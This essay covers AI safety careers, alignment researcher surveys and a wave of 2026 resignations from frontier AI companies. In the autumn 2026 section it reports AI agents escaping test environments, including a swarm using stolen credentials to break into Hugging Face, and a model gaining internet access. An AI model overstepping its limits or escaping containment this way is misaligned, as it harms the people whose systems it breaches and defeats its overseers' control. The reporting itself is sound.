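A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, an announcement of the careers organisation's video channel, was more worried about which people join AI companies than about how many do. He thought that the most ethically motivated people, who might have put up with academic pay and insecurity, had been given "a green light to go for the companies", leaving universities and governments with fewer independent critics to rely on. He wanted 80,000 Hours to mark the riskier company jobs on its job board and to stop showing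 them at the top in the week it released a video. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, extends the complaint to effective altruism as a whole and wants "humanists" to take over the lead.

### Researchers, organisers and managers

A forum user called guneyulasturker, who was planning to build up the field of AI welfare, asked what AI safety had got wrong. As an example, he wrote that many people think the recruitment path has become "over-optimized for researchers".

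MATS's scoring formula for experimental research in summer 2026 shows what this means in practice:

total = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical ability + 0.15 × soft skills.

MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was far from the projects they had chosen. If each item were marked out of ten, a biologist's research score of 8 would drop to 4.8, lowering their total by 1.6 points. Going from 0 to 10 on soft skills would add only 1.5 points, so even an excellent organiser couldn't make up the loss through soft skills.

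The formula is reasonable for choosing people to run experiments, but if the same fellowships are also the main route to running an organisation, excellent managers may never get in. MATS says about 10% of its alumni have helped found AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research, so some researchers do become managers.

The programmes have begun to respond. In autumn 2026 MATS added a track for people who want to found organisations or bring others into the field. The policy institute GovAI now offers a fellowship in London for people in communications, operations and programme management. BlueDot has held an event called *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, with a panel on how to get generalist jobs. The panel's topics included whether applicants are "EA-fluent enough", meaning familiar enough with effective altruism to fit in.

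The path also excludes people who can't leave home for three months. In *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline*, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator describes its 14-week part-time programme for people with jobs, studies or families.

### Too many beginners and too few experienced people

Many people take an introductory course and then get stuck. A researcher who spoke to recent graduates said that some felt the courses had led them to expect a research career if they kept going, when the next step was much harder. A few lost interest in AI safety altogether. He had first noticed the problem two or three years earlier, and thought it was still there in 2026.

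Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, regrets this but sees no easy remedy. Someone Google rejects can go to another large technology company, but AI safety may not have enough other places for the people it turns away. He estimates that only 2,000 to 4,000 people work in the field full-time, and the count of 1,100 for 2025 was probably too low. He thinks many rejected applicants would do best to start a doctorate in computer science or take an ordinary technology job. He also likes the idea of publishing application statistics so that people know their chances.

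At the same time, employers complain that they can't find enough good staff. According to a careers adviser's 2026 summary, METR had about 30 promising projects but could start only one or two a quarter. Both complaints can be true because people who can choose a research question and lead a team are scarce. Until an organisation has more of these people, it can't supervise many beginners, so training more beginners adds to the number waiting for jobs.

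If so, the most useful recruits are people who are already senior in another field. ARENA's 2026 class was its most academically senior so far, and Anthropic's residency and MATS's well-paid posts seem meant for similar people. This may be good for alignment research, but it makes it harder for a twenty-two-year-old who has just discovered the subject through a video to get in.

### Advice on working at frontier AI companies

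In late 2026, 80,000 Hours still answers "it's complicated" to the question of whether someone worried about AI risk should join a frontier AI company. It gives this answer in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which it last substantially revised in August 2024. Introducing the revision, Koehler (2024) wrote that the previous year's events had made 80,000 Hours more concerned about these jobs.

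The organisation mainly recommends roles in alignment research, governance, safety policy and preventing model theft. It advises readers to avoid most others, including product design, sales and research that makes models stronger, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping them. It guesses that much alignment research reduces the danger overall, even when it also speeds up AI.

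It also rejects the popular excuse that somebody else would do a harmful job anyway. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so the next candidate would probably do it less well. If the work is harmful, that is a reason to turn the job down. The founders of the AI companies had used much the same excuse on a larger scale.

80,000 Hours advises those who do join to keep friends outside the company, save enough money to leave and be ready to quit. It warns that high pay and colleagues' views can make people stay longer than they think they should. It also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, whose article it recommends, co-founded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

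Parts of the advice are out of date. It suggests that fine-tuning and other work done after a model's initial training hastens dangerous AI less than making models larger does. But a few weeks after the advice was revised, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its ability to that later stage. A reader who follows this advice today could take a job that advances AI quickly while believing it is fairly harmless.

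Others argue against working at frontier AI companies. The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that no company has a workable plan for aligning AI smarter than people, that one more researcher is unlikely to change this, and that a contract might stop that researcher from taking a discovery elsewhere. In October 2026, Bengio (2026) called on people who care about safety to leave the frontier companies.

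80,000 Hours hasn't gone that far, but it now presents other careers more prominently than it did in 2017. In September 2026, *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* listed advocacy, grantmaking and field-building beside technical research. 80,000 Hours also tells company employees, on the page for people who have just watched its video, that they have influence "that may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI of how to use that influence, one of employees who pressed the company over its political activities and two of people who left.

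## 2024–2026: What alignment researchers say in surveys

Most alignment researchers who have answered surveys want to slow AI down, although most newcomers to AI safety train as researchers and few become campaigners.

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, put a series of statements to about 125 alignment researchers. The three work at AE Studio, a technology company that has its own alignment projects. They found nearly all respondents by posting an online form on LessWrong, and promised to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible person who filled it in.

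More than 60% ("roughly two-thirds" elsewhere in the write-up) agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". Even in a random sample of 125, chance could move a figure of 60% by eight or nine points either way, so the true share might be a bare majority. The statement also covers everything from a six-month pause to a permanent ban, and doesn't specify who would enforce it. Richard Ngo, who has worries about a pause movement, could have agreed with it as easily as Yudkowsky.

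The respondents had an obvious reason to want more time, since they generally doubted that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI arrived, or that it covered the full range of plausible approaches. They were still fairly hopeful about making significant progress by then, though significant progress could still fall short of a solution.

Most also rejected the statement that "advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals", and a rule against alignment research that might advance capabilities. Berg and colleagues suggest that respondents think AI is advancing so quickly that alignment research adds little to its speed. Respondents may instead think that the research speeds AI up noticeably but is worth it. Either way, someone with these views can work on a company's safety team while hoping that a government will slow the company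 down.

### What they believe about one another

Berg and colleagues also asked respondents what the alignment community as a whole believed. Respondents thought the community saw alignment and capabilities work as incompatible and expected AGI within five years, but most of the community held neither view. Respondents also overestimated, by about two and a half times, how much the community values high intelligence over qualities such as hard work and getting on with people.

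They were much better at predicting which kinds of research their colleagues favoured. Tests of dangerous behaviour and the study of models' internal workings ranked highest and theory lowest. Perhaps this was easier because researchers publish papers about their favourite methods and say less in public about their doubts. A researcher who wrongly thinks colleagues disapprove of capabilities work may also keep quiet about taking a job that involves it.

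### Personality, politics and moral values

Katja Grace had guessed that people worried about AI avoid campaigning partly because they dislike conflict. If alignment researchers disliked conflict more than other people do, they would probably score high on agreeableness, a personality trait that includes being co-operative and considerate. Their scores didn't differ significantly from the general population's. They scored higher on openness to new ideas, and also on neuroticism (being prone to worry and other negative emotions), conscientiousness and extraversion, a combination that seems suited to campaigning.

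This comparison is rough because the general population's scores came from an earlier paper that tested the questionnaire. Most of the alignment researchers were under 30, so some of the differences may be due to age or education.

Among moral values, the researchers scored high on compassion and low on traditionalism, which includes respect for authority and custom. Their scores for liberty varied widely but leaned slightly towards it. When Berg and colleagues trained a program to predict people's opinions from their test scores, the liberty score was the most useful for predicting support for a pause. Presumably those who valued liberty most were least keen on a pause, since a government might have to enforce it, but the program's ranking of the scores doesn't show whether a high liberty score predicted more support or less.

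Fewer than 15% of respondents had a strong taste for risk. The roughly 22 respondents who led alignment organisations were unusually optimistic by temperament. This may be because optimists are more willing to start an organisation to solve a problem that others consider hopeless.

About 55% of the sample called themselves politically progressive to some extent, and only four people called themselves conservative. The write-up describes the sample as 84% male and also as having about nine men to every woman, which can both be right only if around 7% of respondents gave another answer or none. The women were somewhat more likely to want alignment to draw on other disciplines and slightly less likely to see it as a matter of controlling AI, but there were only between 11 and 20 women, too few to show much.

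### Who answers a survey on LessWrong?

One reader who started the survey but didn't finish it thought the results deserved "a large grain of salt", because the form was long and many researchers wouldn't know AE Studio, a newcomer. The reader expected those who finished to be fairly junior, often without full-time jobs in the field, and expected the "leaders" among them to run small, informal groups.

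AE Studio replied that about 80% of the respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. The donations are roughly consistent with this, since $3,720 at $40 per eligible respondent implies 93 people, about three-quarters of the sample. The respondents included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR, though an organisation was listed even if only one respondent worked there.

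So the respondents were mostly alignment researchers, but they may not have been typical of the field. LessWrong readers often see arguments from Yudkowsky and his allies, and may be more likely to support a pause than colleagues who never visit the site. Busy researchers at AI companies were probably less likely to see the survey or finish it.

A smaller survey shows how much the choice of respondents can affect the results. CaML, a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, reported polls from 2026 in *What is the alignment community thinking*. One poll asked whether, at the margin, preventing AI from causing suffering on a vast scale was more important than preventing existential risk. On a scale from −5 to 5, a panel of 14 researchers leaned towards agreeing (1.2), while users of the Effective Altruism Forum leaned equally far towards disagreeing. A reader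 pointed out that about five of the 14 worked mainly on animal welfare or the possible feelings of AI systems, which is unusual among alignment researchers. CaML accepted the criticism.

### What the field's leaders want more of

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, the private meeting with the disputed guest list, surveyed the guests beforehand. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers publicly. The guests included many of the field's leaders, so the complaint that only junior people replied does not apply to this survey.

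The guests' median estimate of the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%, with estimates ranging from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, and one guest was thinking mostly of dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Others disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One would not count a future without present-day humans if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

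The organisers also listed 14 kinds of work and asked guests to choose up to three that were most important to give significantly more resources. The leading choices were advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy directed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth. Of the 58 people who answered, 15% chose it, compared with the 21% expected if everyone had picked three options at random.

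Although technical research ranked tenth, the leaders may still think it is more important than the kinds of work ranked above it. Suppose one of them believes the field should spend 60% of its money on technical research and 15% on advocacy. If it now spends 70% and 3%, she will want any extra money to go to advocacy. To prevent this confusion, CaML added a footnote to one of its own poll questions, explaining that the question was about "where the next dollar is best spent".

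In a related question, guests rated whether various dangers should get more or less attention, on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they wanted more work on AI helping a person or group to seize power (0.78) and slightly less on misaligned AI taking over (−0.14), which is the danger that alignment research addresses. Guests who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who expected it later wanted less, perhaps because they thought there was more time. Some guests may have misread the question. A critic guessed that some voted for more of everything, while others assumed a fixed total and felt obliged to cut something.

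This critic, who had also complained about the guest list, objected that the organisers put memos about human takeovers on their reading list and would then report the guests' agreement as the view of the field's leaders. The organisers replied that they soon let guests' votes decide which memos to promote, and that many guests had probably answered before reading any. The complaint about invitations is harder to dismiss, but a skewed guest list wouldn't explain the support for advocacy, because the groups that critics thought might be missing included MIRI and the pause advocates, who are keenest on campaigning.

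"Advocacy" can mean many things besides opposing AI, such as asking a minister to fund safety research. One guest wanted a separate category for a slowdown, pause or moratorium, and would have given it "much more". The answers still differ greatly from 80,000 Hours' 2017 advice.

### How they differ from other AI researchers

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked when people should build AGI, defined as AI better at science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon" over never, soon, or as fast as possible. Their answer suggests why someone might support a long delay without joining a movement against AI.

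However, the survey included very few safety researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, most of whom came through a single fellowship at Cambridge. Their average scores for all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

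Those few disagreed strongly that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, rating the idea 1.29 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.93 among academics in other areas of AI. Across the whole survey, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% thought people generally overstate these risks.

Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. About 63% of respondents had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's reason for expecting capable AI systems to gather power. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject, which could explain some of the correlation. Each respondent read a short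 passage during the survey, in some cases from Bill Joy's essay, but it hardly changed their minds.

Much larger surveys of AI researchers seem to conflict on whether the researchers fear extinction. In 2023, Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and 2,778 took part. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. In 2024, a team at University College London asked researchers what one thing most worried them about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk.

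The difference comes mostly from the questions. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories, and the largest, malicious use, had only 10.6% of answers. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4.0%. Some answers went into more than one category, so this and existential risk together account for at most 7.4%, still a small minority. The answers don't show how many researchers think extinction is a serious possibility, because nobody asked them.

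Experts' answers were similarly scattered in a study that used a different method. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 areas worried them most for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and dangerous capabilities got 21.6%.

Asking directly about extinction can also make a survey look biased. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and so promoted the idea that AI threatens humanity.

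AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that worried people didn't inflate the result by taking part more often. It is weaker evidence that the number itself is reliable, because people with no settled opinion may write 5% for anything that seems unlikely but possible.

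The two teams also criticise each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues dislike asking scientists for predictions, and point out that AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts says its response rate was 15% and the O'Donovan team's was 4%. The O'Donovan team reports 7.6%, but that counts the 7,595 people who opened the survey out of 99,516 invited, and the team analysed only 4,260 responses. A low response rate matters most if people with certain opinions were more likely to reply, which is hard to tell from outside.

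How people come to be in a sample can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the 2023 question to people who had come to an event at Harvard. Before it began, their median answer was about ten times that of the AI researchers:

| Who answered | What the question covered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI, with no time limit | 5% | 16% |
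| Summit guests, 2026 | Any cause, before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at the Harvard event | AI, if unimpeded | 40–60% | 51% |

The wording differs, and AI advanced a great deal after 2023, but the order is what one would expect, because people who attend a meeting about a danger are usually more worried about it than people contacted by email at work.

Respondents to the University College London survey were 81% male, so alignment researchers may be only slightly more male than AI researchers in general.

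The wider field may since have moved closer to alignment researchers' views. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers, 11 of whom worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. In 17 of the interviews, researchers raised the fear that AI would develop faster than people's ability to understand or control it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If the survey's respondents are typical of the field, support for a slowdown no longer distinguishes alignment researchers from other AI researchers.

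### Why supporters of a slowdown keep doing research

More than 60% of AE Studio's respondents wanted to pause or slow AI, but by the 2025 count only about 4% of the field's full-time workers were at the four organisations that campaign or argue for a halt. These surveys measured what researchers believe, which doesn't by itself explain why they chose their jobs. A researcher who supports a pause might stay in research because she thinks politicians will never agree to one, because she is better at mathematics than at public speaking, or because she hasn't found anyone to pay her to campaign.

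Surveys could separate some of these reasons by asking researchers whether they would switch to campaigning for the same salary, or how likely they think a well-funded campaign would be to succeed. Asking the same people every year would also show whether researchers tend to lose faith in a pause soon after joining an AI company, which might mean that their new colleagues and salaries had influenced them. But people don't always know their own motives. Someone who stays in alignment because it is a fascinating puzzle, as Grace suspected of some researchers, may sincerely say that it is the best way to help.

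*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, would ask company researchers whether they are willing to pledge to stop advancing AI for a certain number of months if enough people at every frontier company did the same. Names would stay secret until the pledge took effect, but a website would show how many people had signed at each company. The proposal is based on a guess that many researchers keep working on something they fear because they feel powerless alone.

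The proposal also lists practical reasons to refuse. Researchers might lose their jobs or be unable to live without a salary, and some foreign employees dismissed in the United States would have 60 days to find a new visa sponsor. A researcher who refused to sign might therefore want a pause as much as one who agreed. Even so, the answers would show how much people are prepared to give up for a pause, unlike agreement with a statement on an anonymous form.

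In July 2026, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the American government to help build a plan for slowing AI down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Because they were asking the government to act, they could keep working, so the request required much less of them than the pledge would have.

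## Autumn 2026: Researchers leave the AI companies

In July 2026, AI workers asked the US government for a slowdown, which they could do without leaving their jobs. Over the next three months, several researchers at the same companies resigned.

That summer, about a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In OpenAI's case, a swarm of AI agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face and get information they needed for a task. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added safeguards. Hall (2026) reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts thought the incidents called for tighter oversight rather than panic.

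People had left AI companies over safety before. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (The Next Web). Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts at least four such warnings since 2023 from people more senior than the man whose resignation finally got the public's attention.

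### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned, writing that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

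In *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Coxon told Booth (2026) that AI was speeding up and was not under control. He was most afraid of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems. He wanted the leading companies to at least agree not to accelerate it.

He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. But he said he expected the pressure to race to make companies cut corners. A commentary in Fortune (2026) said his post would have been more valuable with more detail, but praised him for giving up Anthropic shares that would have become his two months after he left. He still has shares in OpenAI.

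Many of his colleagues agreed with him about the danger. He said they had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. People at Anthropic, he said, understood the risk but believed they had to build superintelligence themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. People worried about AI had founded the companies on the same argument.

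### From safety teams to METR

Joe Benton left Anthropic about two weeks before Coxon's announcement became news. He had led its scalable oversight team, which studies how people could supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he explained that he was joining METR, a nonprofit that independently tests AI systems.

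Benton thinks competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety. He also thinks politicians won't restrain AI while the most advanced systems are "invisible to everyone outside the companies". A company could lose control of its AI without the public knowing. The public found out about the Hugging Face break-in because the agents had got onto the open internet. He wants companies to report accidents and near misses, disclose how quickly their models are improving, and let outsiders check whether they keep to their safety rules.

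On 13 September, Josh Engels announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind's safety team, also for METR. 刘 (2026), in *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, gives Engels's reasons. He had long put the chance of losing control of AI above 20%, and the recent incidents had made him more worried. He thought models were becoming less aligned. He had turned down jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said the industry had "no adults in the room". At METR he plans to study how training produces misaligned behaviour and whether current remedies are adequate.

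The report cautions that much of the worrying behaviour appeared in tests designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in is stronger evidence because the agents attacked a real company.

### The company heads call for a slowdown

Some senior people at the companies had expressed similar doubts before Coxon resigned. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once someone understands how serious the stakes are, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Hours before Coxon's announcement, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was wondering for the first time "if things are moving too fast", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

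Dario Amodei then called for the industry to control the pace of frontier AI. He thought swarms of AI agents might take over a great deal of complex work on the internet within 6 to 12 months, and he wanted stricter safety measures in place first. His competitors Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. Later that month, Altman and Amodei addressed the United Nations Security Council along with Yoshua Bengio, who thought their speeches were very similar to his. Bengio told the council that the companies admit their products could be catastrophic but "offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

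The company heads mainly wanted governments or rivals to help impose restraint on everyone. Their calls didn't commit their own companies to stop, and The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had withdrawn a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and talk of dangerous power can make a product sound valuable. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that the calls were self-serving but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

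The calls could still be sincere. In the middle range of Katja Grace's game, each side wants to do whatever the other does. A company head in that position would race while asking for a binding slowdown. He would also ask for one if he only wanted to protect his lead. Voluntary restraint that costs his company money would help to distinguish these motives.

### Robinson and other former employees

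On 3 October, David Robinson published an account in The Atlantic of his resignation from OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the writing of its framework for handling dangerous capabilities, and been responsible for the safety reports on 12 frontier releases. The Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026) summarises his argument in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*

Robinson objects to releasing a product, finding out what goes wrong and then fixing it. This works for ordinary software, but it becomes intolerable as the possible damage grows. He wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where one person's mistake shouldn't be enough to cause a disaster. He and his colleagues were so busy moving from one release to the next that they had little time to consider such a change. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when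 needed (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, October 2026).

Two days later, New York magazine published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. According to the newsletter, many had known about the danger when they joined, and some had joined because of it. They later lost faith in the companies' leaders.

Coxon told the magazine that he decided to leave after a conversation about Anthropic's plans for the coming year. Some of the people in it no longer expected regulation in time, let alone international co-operation. Jeff Wu, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought each company had a way of justifying its decision to keep building AI. OpenAI pointed to the benefits and played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic emphasised the risks but told itself that it had to compete with OpenAI and China because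 they were irresponsible.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024, compared this reasoning to running up a moral debt. A company gathers power now and promises to use it for good later, but it can postpone keeping that promise for as long as it has a rival. He said OpenAI's leaders were good at listening to people's worries and agreeing with them, but then did nothing.

These accounts come from people who gave up on their employers. Someone who raised a concern and got a release delayed would have had less reason to leave, so the interviews can't show how often persuasion inside a company works. Not everyone left because they feared extinction. Some objected to military work, and Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, was concerned about people who would lose their jobs.

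Those who left have mostly gone into testing, auditing or forecasting:

| Person | Job at the company | Left | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher, OpenAI | 2024 | Started the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts |
| Miles Brundage | Head of policy research, OpenAI | 2024 | Founded AVERI, which works on independent audits |
| Joe Benton | Head of a safety team, Anthropic | August 2026 | METR |
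| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic | September 2026 | Hopes to explain to the public what AI may bring |
| Josh Engels | Safety researcher, Google DeepMind | September 2026 | METR |

Testing uses skills that the departing researchers already have, and METR could offer them paid work. Benton also sees testing as a step towards restraint, because he expects voters and politicians to act only once they can see what the companies are doing. A researcher who opposes the companies' race may therefore think that evaluations will slow it more than protest marches would.

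### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reported both sides of the dispute for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what they had shared or with whom.

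The researchers gave their account of the dismissals in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above its short-term interests. The three also feared that their colleagues would now be less willing to disagree openly.

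Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without knowing what information was involved. A company has to protect its secrets, and a safety researcher could break a reasonable rule with good intentions. But the effect on the people who remain depends only partly on who is right. If they don't know which conversations with outside testers could get them fired, they will probably say less.

### Bengio's argument for leaving

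On 8 October Bengio published an open letter to the researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He asked those who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He admitted that he had once played down the risks because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He said he wasn't judging anyone who stayed.

Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. A safety team can even help a company go faster. Suppose it finds a way to stop a model from lying to customers, which lets the company release the model in March instead of June. The model is safer, but rivals are under pressure to respond three months sooner.

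Bengio also rejects the reasons the companies give for racing. They say that China must not get to self-improving AI first, and each American company claims that only it would use the technology morally. He replies that neither country, nor any of the companies, is prepared to build such AI safely. If so, there is little to gain from making sure the right one wins. He doesn't expect governments to regulate the companies in time, even though the companies are asking them to.

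Finally, he thinks the people who leave could do more good elsewhere. His own nonprofit, LawZero, had just won its large grant from Canada and Germany, and he wrote that it now lacked time and people. So Bengio was recruiting for his own organisation, though anyone who believed in its project would want good researchers to join. Critics think the project may come too late to matter, because frontier models are improving quickly and are expensive to match.

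The argument is strongest for people like Coxon, whose work makes models more powerful, because a company loses some of its ability to race when they leave. If a safety researcher leaves, the company may race just as fast with less protection. For safety researchers, Bengio therefore has to show that their work does little good at the company or would do more good elsewhere.

### The argument for staying

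Bengio accepts that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. They can study a model months before outsiders do and watch how it changes during training. METR and similar groups see only what a company agrees to show them. If a new danger first appears in an unreleased model, someone inside the company will have to notice it.

In an older forum discussion, *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked*, one participant argued that access to what is going on at the leading companies could justify even a largely ceremonial safety job, but doubted that most of these jobs were ceremonial. Outside testers also need contacts inside the companies. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident depended partly on employees like Korbak, and would have been harder if everyone who cared about safety had already resigned.

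Employees can also influence what a company does. Imagine ten people advise on whether to release a model, and six want to delay it. If three of the six resign on principle, those who remain favour release by four to three. The most worried people are the most likely to answer Bengio's letter, so companies could lose the staff most willing to object.

The companies would then have to fill the posts. Fellowships such as MATS produce plenty of applicants, but few have led a team or know a company's systems well. 80,000 Hours argues against taking harmful jobs partly because the next candidate would probably do them less well, and so do less harm. The same reasoning favours staying in a job that reduces the danger, because a replacement would probably reduce it less.

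Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, accepts most of Coxon's warning but continues to work there. He wrote that Coxon was right and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Hubinger admitted Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and isn't clearly heading towards one. Hubinger also thinks Anthropic is trying its best. Benton, who used to report to him, says Hubinger is sincere and has worked on the problem for almost a decade. Samuel Marks, another senior researcher at Anthropic, also publicly supported Coxon's account, according to The Peak.

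The admission that there is no plan can be a reason to stay at Anthropic, since somebody has to look for one and the company has the models, computing power and colleagues for the job. But it can also be a reason to leave, since Anthropic is still building more capable systems without a plan. The choice depends largely on whether Anthropic would stop if its safety researchers told it to, which is harder to rely on now that it has dropped its pledge to halt.

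People who stay can also say publicly that their companies should slow down. Hubinger's warning attracted attention partly because he still worked at Anthropic. Some alignment researchers want more safety staff to speak out, so that the public knows how many of them think the whole effort should stop. Others disagree because they don't think a ban is the best plan. The dismissals at OpenAI may make speaking out look riskier, whatever the reason for them.

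A capabilities researcher who shares Coxon's fears has a strong reason to leave. Whether a safety researcher should leave depends more on the particular job. Findings that have stopped or changed a release are good evidence that staying is useful, but a researcher who has seen managers agree with every concern and change nothing, as Kokotajlo did, has a good reason to go.

### Stopping together

Someone who resigns alone can worry that the race will continue without them. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposes a conditional pledge meant to remove that worry, under which nobody stops until enough people at every frontier company have signed.

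Suppose three companies have 1,000 researchers each, and the pledge takes effect once half the researchers at each company have signed. If 700 sign at the first company, 600 at the second and 300 at the third, everyone keeps working and no company falls behind. If another 200 sign at the third, 1,800 people stop work at once. Because the names stay secret until the pledge takes effect, a researcher can sign without first confronting their employer.

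The company whose staff are least worried can therefore prevent the pledge from taking effect. Coxon thinks many more people at OpenAI than at Anthropic came for the money or haven't thought much about the stakes. A lower threshold would be easier to reach, but fewer people would stop, and the companies might carry on with the remaining staff. A company left out of the count could also catch up.

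The pledge may become less effective if researchers wait too long. Coxon told New York magazine that researchers still have to supply ideas and direction, but that a later generation of models might come up with ideas as good as theirs. Once AI systems can do most of the research, a company could continue its work while its researchers were on strike.

Companies could instead agree among themselves to slow down. Benton is optimistic that engineers can build the tools to make this possible, and thinks even keeping progress at its present speed might be a win. But he warns that companies that made such an agreement could be prosecuted or sued under competition law. A government that wanted a slowdown could give them legal protection without designing the whole agreement itself.

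### What had changed by December

OpenAI did change some of its practices that autumn. It paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause began less than two weeks after Coxon's resignation, but the model's internet access was the more immediate reason for it. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release.

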